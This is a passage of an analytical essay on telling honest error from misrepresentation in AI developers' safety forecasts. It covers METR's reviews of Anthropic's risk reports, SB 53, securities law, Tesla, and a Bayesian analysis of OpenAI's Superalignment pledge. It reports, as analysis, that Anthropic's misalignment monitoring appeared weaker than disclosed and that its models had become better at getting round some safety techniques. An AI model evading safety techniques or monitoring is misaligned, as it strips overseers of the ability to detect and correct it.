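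| Unconditional pause dropped | Before a model had triggered it | The policy requires publication only by the day a change takes effect | Largely, since competitors existed in 2023 | More reporting, outside reviews and a conditional pause |

None of these signs is decisive. Honest forecasters also revise their dates late, because problems often emerge when the work is nearly due. But an honest company has no particular reason to revise only in its own favour. If most of its changes over several years make goals easier and few make them harder, it is more likely that the company is trying to escape its commitments. Anthropic's record on the roadmap is mixed by this measure, since it postponed one goal and retired another but also enlarged its package of security improvements.

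Replacement is the hardest sign to judge for version 3.0. Anthropic now has to publish risk reports every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outsiders can check far more than they could in 2023. But publishing a report does not require Anthropic to stop a training run, so the company has replaced a constraint with a duty to explain itself. Readers will consider the two nearly equivalent only if they think publicity restrains companies.

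The policy also gives Anthropic a large say in when it must face outside review. A full review is compulsory only when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's leaders, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, decide whether a report meets these conditions. The company has gone beyond the minimum by giving METR access before considering these conditions met.

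### What METR found inside

METR's reviews are the closest thing so far to an independent audit of a developer's safety claims. They assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are now, and do not grade its roadmap or check whether it meets its dates. But they are useful here because they compare what a company told the public with what it knew.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people are generally bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by later tests of the model and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a field of research. An auditor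 who checked only whether the rating was correct would have missed that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

Anthropic published its next report in August, covering models up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. In February 2026, it had listed such filters among its protections. It may not have known about the gap then. But an outsider checking published documents would have recorded the safeguard as delivered, and only someone inspecting the systems could have found that it was partly switched off.

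METR examined the new report's case on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

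That review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but used neither right. A veto could still create a selection effect, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. This review's harsh conclusions make that less of a worry here.

METR had much better access for its work on automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. They saw internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI, including test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual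 requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself or get the chance to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October.

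In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

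Both the public statement and the private belief put the most likely value under two, but Anthropic left out the uncertainty. Someone whose best estimate is just below two, and could be wrong in either direction, should think there is a substantial chance that the true value is higher than two. A reader of the public statement would have thought there was almost none. The omission mattered because a doubling of the pace was close to the policy's threshold for concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

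This is better evidence of misleading communication than any missed date on the roadmap, because it compares a public statement with a private one about the same quantity at the same time. It is weaker evidence of intent, because Anthropic gave METR the private version knowing that METR would publish a review, and a company trying to hide the difference would have had good reason not to. A cautious editor trying to protect confidential figures could also have cut the caveat along with the numbers.

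### What readers could not see

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

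Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what fills them, which METR itself wrote was "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would help to show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

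Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing methods that speed up AI development could increase the danger. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. METR saw the material and could have objected if the redactions had reversed the meaning of its findings, which makes that kind of abuse unlikely. Anthropic could still have been one-sided in choosing which sensitive-seeming details to redact.

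Even the limited public evidence allowed others to reach conclusions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra compared the public report with the version of the scaling policy in force since July. Under that version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it, days after Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently" do so. In an amended share filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

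Reaching the threshold early also affects how the roadmap should be scored. Anthropic had written that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and that it expected to have accomplished most of its listed goals by then. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold, it had finished the security projects, the automated red-teaming and the policy roadmap, at least by its own grading. The automated attack investigations and the central record of AI development were still open, and it had retired the alignment goal. Anthropic could still complete both open goals on time, by 1 January 2027. But the dates were useful to the public mainly as a forecast that the safeguards would be ready before the danger, and that forecast can be wrong even if Anthropic meets every date.

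## Where the law separates an honest mistake from a misleading statement

Anthropic agreed to show METR its private figures, but a court can order a company to hand over such figures. Judges have long had to decide whether people whose forecasts proved wrong had lied. Some of the rules they apply depend on what the speaker believed and others on whether the speaker had good grounds, so a company can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

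### California's rule for safety statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The rule exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

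The exemption requires both good faith and reasonable grounds, so sincerity alone is not enough. Suppose a chief executive announces that protection against the theft of model weights will be ready in June, and it isn't. If she relied on a realistic schedule from her engineers, the exemption covers her. If she privately expected December, she loses it for lack of good faith, however plausible June looked to outsiders. She also loses it if she sincerely believed in June but had asked no one, when the company's last three projects of this kind had each taken a year. In that last case, the state could defeat her claim to the exemption without proving what she privately believed.

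Even if a company loses the exemption, the state must still show that its announcement was false or misleading, and missing the date alone does not make a forecast a false statement. The state would most likely argue that an unqualified "ready in June" implies that the company has some basis for the date. SB 53 does not explain how its rule applies to forecasts, so a court would have to decide.

The definitions narrow the rule further. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon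 of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The rule would probably cover a date for protecting model weights, but not Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

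Legislators had considered a stricter law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' objections. They cut the top penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the exemption for statements that were sincere and reasonable.

### Records and witnesses

SB 53 also creates evidence that an investigator could use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. When a developer redacts a document it is legally required to publish, it must keep the full text for five years. The state could compare a public statement with what the developer had written privately at about the same time. Outsiders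 can't, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a serious danger to the public, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own superiors. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

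These protections would not have covered everyone who spoke about OpenAI's Superalignment team. They do not cover talking to journalists, and legislators removed coverage for contractors. A researcher who worked on long-term alignment might also struggle to show that the job included managing the risk of incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to employees these protections do not cover.

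### The complaint about a coding model

The Midas Project made an early allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. As Gallagher describes the complaint, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI stated in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

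OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026). Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

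The complaint raises two legal questions, because SB 53 penalises a large developer both for failing to comply with its own framework and for making misleading statements about compliance. The exemption for good faith applies only to statements. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own rules, that could excuse what it wrote about them but not a failure to follow them. The admission on page 29 helps OpenAI against a charge of misleading readers, at least those who reached that page, but it could help the state prove non-compliance.

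According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model. This is a fairly strong argument about reasonableness, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed the wording at any time. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have brought a case.

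Developers can reduce their legal exposure by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. A false statement about following the scaling policy could still break the rule against false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But Anthropic's duty to follow its own framework applies to the compliance framework, which promises less than the scaling policy.

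New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in their safety documents. Under that wording, the chief executive who sincerely believed in June without asking anyone would be safe in New York but not in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, so the amended text may remove this difference. The agreement set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

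### How securities law protects forecasts

US securities law gives forecasts by listed companies much more protection. In 1995 Congress worried that companies would stop publishing projections if shareholders sued over every one they missed, so it created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in private lawsuits. A forecast is protected if the company identifies it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false or misleading. When the speaker is a company, they must prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with that knowledge, so an engineer's private doubts are not enough.

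The federal safe harbour protects a company's forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Several appeals courts have concluded that good warnings are enough even if the company did not believe the forecast. On that view, the safe harbour can protect a forecaster who lied. Other judges have been reluctant to call a warning meaningful when the company already knew that the danger had arrived. California's SB 53 exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so it can penalise a sincere forecaster whose statement was unreasonable.

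Courts also dismiss claims about puffery, meaning statements so vague or obviously promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on them. This doctrine would probably protect a company that wrote "safety is at the heart of everything we do", but probably not one that wrote "every model released this year will have passed an outside test".

The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in the company's registration statement, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Forecasts in filings still have some protection under Rule 175, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1979. Under that rule, a forecast is not fraudulent unless the company lacked a reasonable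 basis for it or did not make it in good faith, which is almost the same test as SB 53's.

### When a sincere opinion misleads

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) is the Supreme Court's main decision on sincere opinions that turn out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. Investors sued under section 11, but they did not claim that Omnicare's managers had disbelieved the statement when they made it.

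The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But anyone who states an opinion also asserts that they hold it, so a company that states an opinion it does not hold has made a false statement. A statement of opinion may also include other factual claims. If a developer writes that it believes its safeguard will be ready in June because outside testing has finished, the claim that testing has finished is a statement of fact that can be true or false.

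The Court added that a sincere opinion can still mislead through what it leaves out. Investors reasonably assume that a company had some appropriate basis for its opinion. If a company states "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers have advised the opposite, a reader may be misled even if the managers believe the statement. A company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, because readers know that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence. It would not normally have to disclose one junior lawyer's disagreement, for example. Investors who sue must identify particular facts about the basis for the opinion whose omission made the statement misleading.

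A date that a press office picked because it sounded right would be open to challenge under this reasoning. A lie is hard to prove when no private estimate contradicts the public one, but an investor could still argue that the date implied the developer had some basis for it.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its registration statement took effect on 18 November, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers of those shares could recover at most that amount under section 11, and only if they showed a material misstatement and the shares fell in value. Still, a false safety statement in the registration statement could cost far more than one that breaks SB 53.

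Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so the SEC's permission to go ahead was not a judgement on its contents. It also describes the company's legal form as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". A court would probably treat that commitment as too general to support a legal claim. The cover also contains facts that are easier to check, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's general power to elect directors who will form a majority of the board.

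*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an opinion from elsewhere in the filing: "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment". Anthropic presumably does believe this. To challenge the statement under *Omnicare*, an investor would have to find an omitted fact that undermined what it implied, such as a secret decision to stop funding safety research, and nothing suggests that there was one.

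Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", Nolan reported. Such warnings usually protect a company, but several courts have held that a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. If Anthropic already knew that its measurements had become less reliable, saying "may decline" could mislead investors. The company partly addressed this by disclosing that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques.

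Between 2 and 10 November, Anthropic updated one such warning to say that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, rather than that it might soon do so. Under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so the earlier wording would matter little in court even if it had been too cautious. The prospect of liability may have encouraged the correction, but so may METR's assessment, published on 5 November.

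Before the filing became public, The State of AI argued that if Anthropic described the risks as its own staff did, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers an admission to quote, and if it played them down, one of its alignment science leads would be on record contradicting it. Under *Omnicare*, the second danger is smaller than it sounds, because a company can sincerely disagree with an employee, and investors could read this employee's views for themselves. It would be worse for Anthropic if most of its experts had privately told its leaders that a safety claim was wrong.

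Trading was due to begin on 19 November, so courts have had almost no time to consider any of these points. Anthropic's later forecasts will get more protection than those in its prospectus. Now that it is a listed company, it can use the safe harbour for a date it announces in 2027.

### Tesla's self-driving dates

Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla show how these rules work on a long series of missed dates.

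| Date of forecast | What Musk predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 |
| January 2021 | Teslas would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year | Drivers still had to supervise |
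| January 2022 | He would be shocked if they were not safer than a human that year | Drivers still had to supervise |

Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

There is also some evidence of what people at Tesla knew. In March 2021, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company about Musk's claim that its cars would soon need no driver. Their note of the call, released through a public records request, attributes to Tesla's director of Autopilot software the view that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality". According to the same note, Tesla also gave an innocent explanation, which was that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. The company said it couldn't tell whether that rate would be fast enough to make the cars driverless by the end of the year. The call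 therefore shows that a senior engineer doubted the forecast, but it doesn't establish that Musk did.

Shareholders have had little success suing Tesla over its forecasts. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Tesla's statements that it was "on track" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. The investors alleged that employees had warned Musk that the target was unrealistic. The court held that saying the company was "on track" for a future goal was a forward-looking statement, so the safe harbour covered it. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit over statements about self-driving, largely because the statements concerned future plans, were too vague, or had not been shown to be false when Musk and Tesla made them.

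Tesla owners got further by arguing that Tesla had told buyers from 2016 that its cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers replied, "Mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud." In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue, because the claim about hardware described the cars as they were when Tesla sold them. In August 2025 she allowed many California buyers to sue as a group. She reasoned that people interested in the self-driving package would probably have visited Tesla's website, where the company had made the hardware claim for years. She did not decide whether Tesla had misled them.

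California's Department of Motor Vehicles challenged Tesla's product names. State law forbids carmakers to advertise with statements that they know, or should know with reasonable care, are untrue or misleading, so the regulator did not have to prove that Tesla had lied. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers, but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars would take effect. In February 2026 the regulator dropped the suspension because Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of the other product. Tesla went to court in February to overturn the finding.

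Ten years after the coast-to-coast forecast, none of these rulings establishes whether Musk believed his dates. Tesla got into legal trouble mainly for how it described cars it was already selling. AI developers should expect the same, which makes a statement like "our filters are running" riskier than "our filters will be ready by June". Anthropic's February 2026 statement about its bioweapon filters, for example, may have been accurate for customers, but the filters were off for its contractors' chats. If anyone challenged the statement under SB 53, Anthropic would have to show both that it was sincere and that it was reasonable not to have checked.

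### What a lawsuit can uncover and what it can't reach

Courts can obtain evidence that journalists and auditors usually can't. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's head of Autopilot software had to testify about a 2016 video of a car driving itself. He said that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, and that drivers had taken over during test runs. In a similar case about OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, the court could require the company to produce its quarterly compute budgets, and lawyers could ask Murati under oath when she first thought the promise unrealistic.

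Investors often can't prove that executives disbelieved a forecast. In private securities suits, they normally receive no documents until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. They therefore need detailed evidence of what executives knew before they can demand the files that would prove it. This is partly why leaks and former employees matter so much in these cases. SB 53's design has an advantage here, because an Attorney General can demand documents before suing. Many lawsuits also settle without any finding about what anyone believed.

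Vague statements are legally safer at almost every step. A court could do little with Google DeepMind's aim to have its framework "fully implemented", because a judge would struggle to decide what that meant. Private plaintiffs must usually also show that a statement affected them. Judge Lin could infer that Tesla's customers had read its website, but someone harmed by a missing safeguard may never have seen the developer's forecast or bought anything because of it. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting the state sue even if no victim relied on the statement.

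Even if perfectly enforced, California's law would not cover forecasts that were sincere and reasonable but wrong. A safeguard that arrives a year late leaves people just as exposed even if its developer had good grounds for the original date. California exempted such forecasts deliberately, and probably wisely, because a developer that risked a fine for every honest mistake could easily avoid fines by no longer publishing dates.

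## Weighing the evidence on a single forecast

Most people who judge a missed safety date can't order anyone to hand over documents. They have a few weak pieces of evidence, some pointing towards misrepresentation and some towards honest error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how to combine them. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

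The odds here compare misrepresentation with honest error. Odds of 1 to 4 mean that misrepresentation is a quarter as probable as honest error, which gives it a probability of 20 percent. With several pieces of evidence, an observer multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio in turn and then converts the result:

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds of misrepresentation against honest error. If the odds were 1 to 4, they become 3 to 4, or a 43 percent probability. Treating the ratio itself as the odds ignores the starting odds, a mistake similar to what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5 percent of unrelated people would match by chance. If the blood was 1 percent likely to be his before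 the test, the match raises that to about 17 percent. The fallacy is to conclude from the 5 percent figure alone that the blood is 95 percent likely to be his.

### How strong each kind of evidence is

Nobody appears to have measured likelihood ratios for AI developers' forecasts, so the ones in this table are judgements.

| Evidence | Direction | Illustrative ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Almost neutral | 1 to 1.4 | Honest forecasters are often late too |
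| Ignoring a known record of delays | Slightly towards misrepresentation | 1 to 2 | Kahneman's curriculum expert did this, apparently in good faith |
| Vague wording | Slightly towards misrepresentation | 1 to 1.5 | It leaves a way out, but people in a hurry are vague too |
| A strong motive | Slightly towards misrepresentation | 1 to 1.2 | Nearly every developer gains from an early date |
| An earlier internal estimate that contradicts the public one | Strongly towards misrepresentation | 10 or more | A sincere speaker rarely contradicts an estimate they know of and accept |
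| Resources withheld from the start | Towards misrepresentation | 1.5 to 3 | A sincere company would usually begin to deliver |
| Prompt disclosure of a slip | Towards honest error | 0.5 to 0.8 | A company that wanted to mislead would gain by staying silent |
| An admission against interest | Towards honest error | 0.3 to 0.8 | It costs the speaker something, unless outsiders already knew |

Most of these ratios are low by the standards of forensic science. The forensic laboratory NFC reports its findings on a scale that runs up to level four, and every ratio between one-sixth and 6 falls at level zero (NIST, 2024). Only the contradicting internal estimate could get beyond level zero by itself.

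### The Superalignment pledge in numbers

OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of its compute to superintelligence alignment is a good example because the evidence is mixed. The claim to test is that whoever approved the pledge did not expect OpenAI to keep it. Every number in the calculation is illustrative.

Starting odds of 1 to 4 are roughly in line with the finding by Flyvbjerg and colleagues that slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of error in 25 percent of rail projects. The rail forecasts they studied had already proved inaccurate, and the promoters had a strong motive to slant them. Applying separate likelihood ratios for the missed promise and for OpenAI's motive would therefore count both twice.

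| Evidence | Illustrative ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20 percent |
| The team never got the promised share | 1 | 0.25 | 20 percent |
| OpenAI did not define how to calculate the share | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27 percent |
| Leaders refused the team resources from early on | 3 | 1.125 | 53 percent |

The last ratio depends on a disputed fact, because only one of Kahn's six sources said the shortages began at the start. Suppose dishonest leaders had a 60 percent chance of refusing resources early, and sincere leaders had a 20 percent chance. If leaders certainly refused resources early, the ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3.

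A single witness may be wrong about the timing, though. Suppose the witness is 2.7 times as likely to describe early refusals if they happened as if they didn't. The ratio for the testimony is then

(0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8) ≈ 1.5

Using 1.5 instead of 3 lowers the probability of misrepresentation from 53 to 36 percent. So whether OpenAI probably misled people depends on how much we trust one anonymous person's memory.

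The starting odds matter just as much.

| Starting odds (illustrative) | Result if the last ratio is 3 | Result if the last ratio is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 33 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 to 4 | 53 percent | 36 percent |
| 1 to 1 | 82 percent | 69 percent |

Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 that OpenAI misrepresented its intentions needs a combined ratio of 76 to become 95 percent sure that it did. The evidence in the example provides 4.5, which is enough only for someone who was already 81 percent sure before seeing it. To become 95 percent sure that the pledge was sincere, someone starting from the same odds needs a combined ratio of about 0.2, but nothing in the example has a ratio below 1.

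Strong evidence makes the starting odds much less important. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a paternity case in which only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes. Even if the tested man had only a 1 percent chance of being the father beforehand, the match would raise it to about 92 percent. An internal forecast of OpenAI's compute from June 2023 might shift the odds about as much, in either direction.

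New evidence can also overturn a fairly confident conclusion. A British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, but an appeal court later reversed the conviction. In a model of the case reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence at her trial raised the probability of guilt from 8 to 70 percent. Evidence that the first son had been ill then lowered it to less than half a percent. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets could change the estimate for the pledge as much.

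Only a minority of legal scholars support using numbers to weigh evidence in this way. Critics object that the probabilities are subjective and that decimal points make the answer look objective. This is a good reason not to quote "53 percent" as a finding about OpenAI. But someone who simply declares the pledge a lie has also made unstated assumptions about the starting odds and the early refusals.

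### Counting the same evidence twice

If all six of Kahn's sources had described early refusals, their accounts together would justify a ratio of at most 3. The six would have been describing the same refusals, which are only three times as probable under misrepresentation as under honest optimism, and additional witnesses would only make it more certain that the refusals happened. An observer who gave each account its own ratio of 3 would multiply the odds of misrepresentation by 729 and wrongly conclude that it was 99.6 percent certain.

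An evaluator can easily count the same evidence twice when a second news outlet repeats a leak or interviews the same people. Counting the early refusals twice would raise the result from 53 to 77 percent. Evidence in a company's favour can overlap too. NDTV quotes a post by Sam Altman from 1 August 2024 that repeats the broad reading of the pledge in OpenAI's letter to senators. The letter and the post give the same company position, so they should count once.

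Different facts can also depend on each other. At Clark's trial, a paediatrician put the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. Squaring is valid only if the deaths were independent, but a shared genetic or environmental cause could have made a second death far more likely after the first.

The vague wording of OpenAI's pledge and the early refusals may be linked in a similar way. If nobody had settled how much compute the team should get each year, even sincere leaders might have refused requests without realising that they were falling behind. The ratio for the second fact should therefore take the first as given:

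combined ratio = ratio for vague wording × ratio for early refusals, given vague wording

If the vagueness raises sincere leaders' chance of refusing early from 20 to 30 percent and leaves dishonest leaders' chance at 60 percent, the second ratio falls from 3 to 2 and the final probability falls from 53 to 43 percent.

### More than two explanations

Odds convert into a probability only if the two explanations cover every possibility and can't both be true. UK government guidance on forensic science likewise tells experts to weigh their findings against at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions. "Lied" and "made an honest mistake" don't cover every possibility if the second excludes leaders who talked themselves into the pledge or who later changed their priorities.

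Intelligence analysts deal with this by drawing a matrix with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each explanation. The method goes back to Richards Heuer's writings, and the National Academies call it perhaps the best known structured technique in intelligence analysis. The matrix below splits the sincere explanations in two, again with illustrative numbers.

| | Misrepresentation | Sincere overoptimism, including motivated reasoning | Later change of priorities |
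|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Relative probability of vague wording | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of early refusals | 60 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Final probability | 53 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent |

Each figure in the last row is the product of the figures above it, divided by the sum of the three columns' products. The missed promise has no row because it is about equally probable under every explanation. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide to the method, advises analysts to delete such evidence and try to disprove explanations rather than confirm them.

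The probability of misrepresentation is still 53 percent, but most of the remaining probability in the matrix goes to the explanation that leaders believed something convenient. An observer who left that explanation out and compared misrepresentation only with a change of priorities would overestimate it at 82 percent, because a later change can't easily explain early refusals. The explanations can also overlap. A leader might have half believed the pledge in July and then found other uses for the chips, which no single column describes well.

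### More than one mind

OpenAI did not have a single belief about the pledge. Its announcement names Leike and Sutskever as authors, while Kahn's sources linked the refusals to McGrew and Murati. If Leike and Sutskever sincerely expected to get the compute and other people refused it, the refusals are weak evidence of what Leike and Sutskever believed.

Sutskever, one of the pledge's authors, testified in 2026 that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board removed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His concerns would therefore have begun well before the pledge. This shows that a company's public statement can conceal serious disagreement among the people behind it, though it doesn't show that Sutskever doubted the 20 percent.

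A claim about intent should therefore name a person and a date, such as "Altman did not expect in July 2023 that the team would get the compute". The refused requests are evidence about what the team received, but showing what Altman believed when OpenAI made the promise takes further evidence. Forensic scientists similarly treat a DNA match as evidence about who left a trace, and need more to show that this person committed the crime.

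### When intent matters for a decision

A regulator who only needs a realistic date can usually rely on reference class forecasting, without deciding whether the developer was honest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a version that also adjusts for how well the forecaster's past predictions matched the results:

corrected forecast = class average + correlation × (original forecast − class average)

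In their example, a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.6. The corrected forecast is $5.2 billion. If a developer expects to finish a safeguard in 12 months and similar ones took 18 on average, the same correlation gives 14.4 months. If the developer picks dates only to please its audience, the correlation may be close to zero, in which case the regulator should use 18 months. With a long enough record, the regulator could measure the correlation without asking about motives. AI developers have no such record yet, so the regulator may have to rely on an opinion about their honesty instead.

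Intent also matters if the regulator corrects the same developer's forecasts repeatedly. A sincere but optimistic developer has no reason to change its forecasts when it learns that the regulator adds 30 percent, but a dishonest one can offset the correction by announcing an earlier date.

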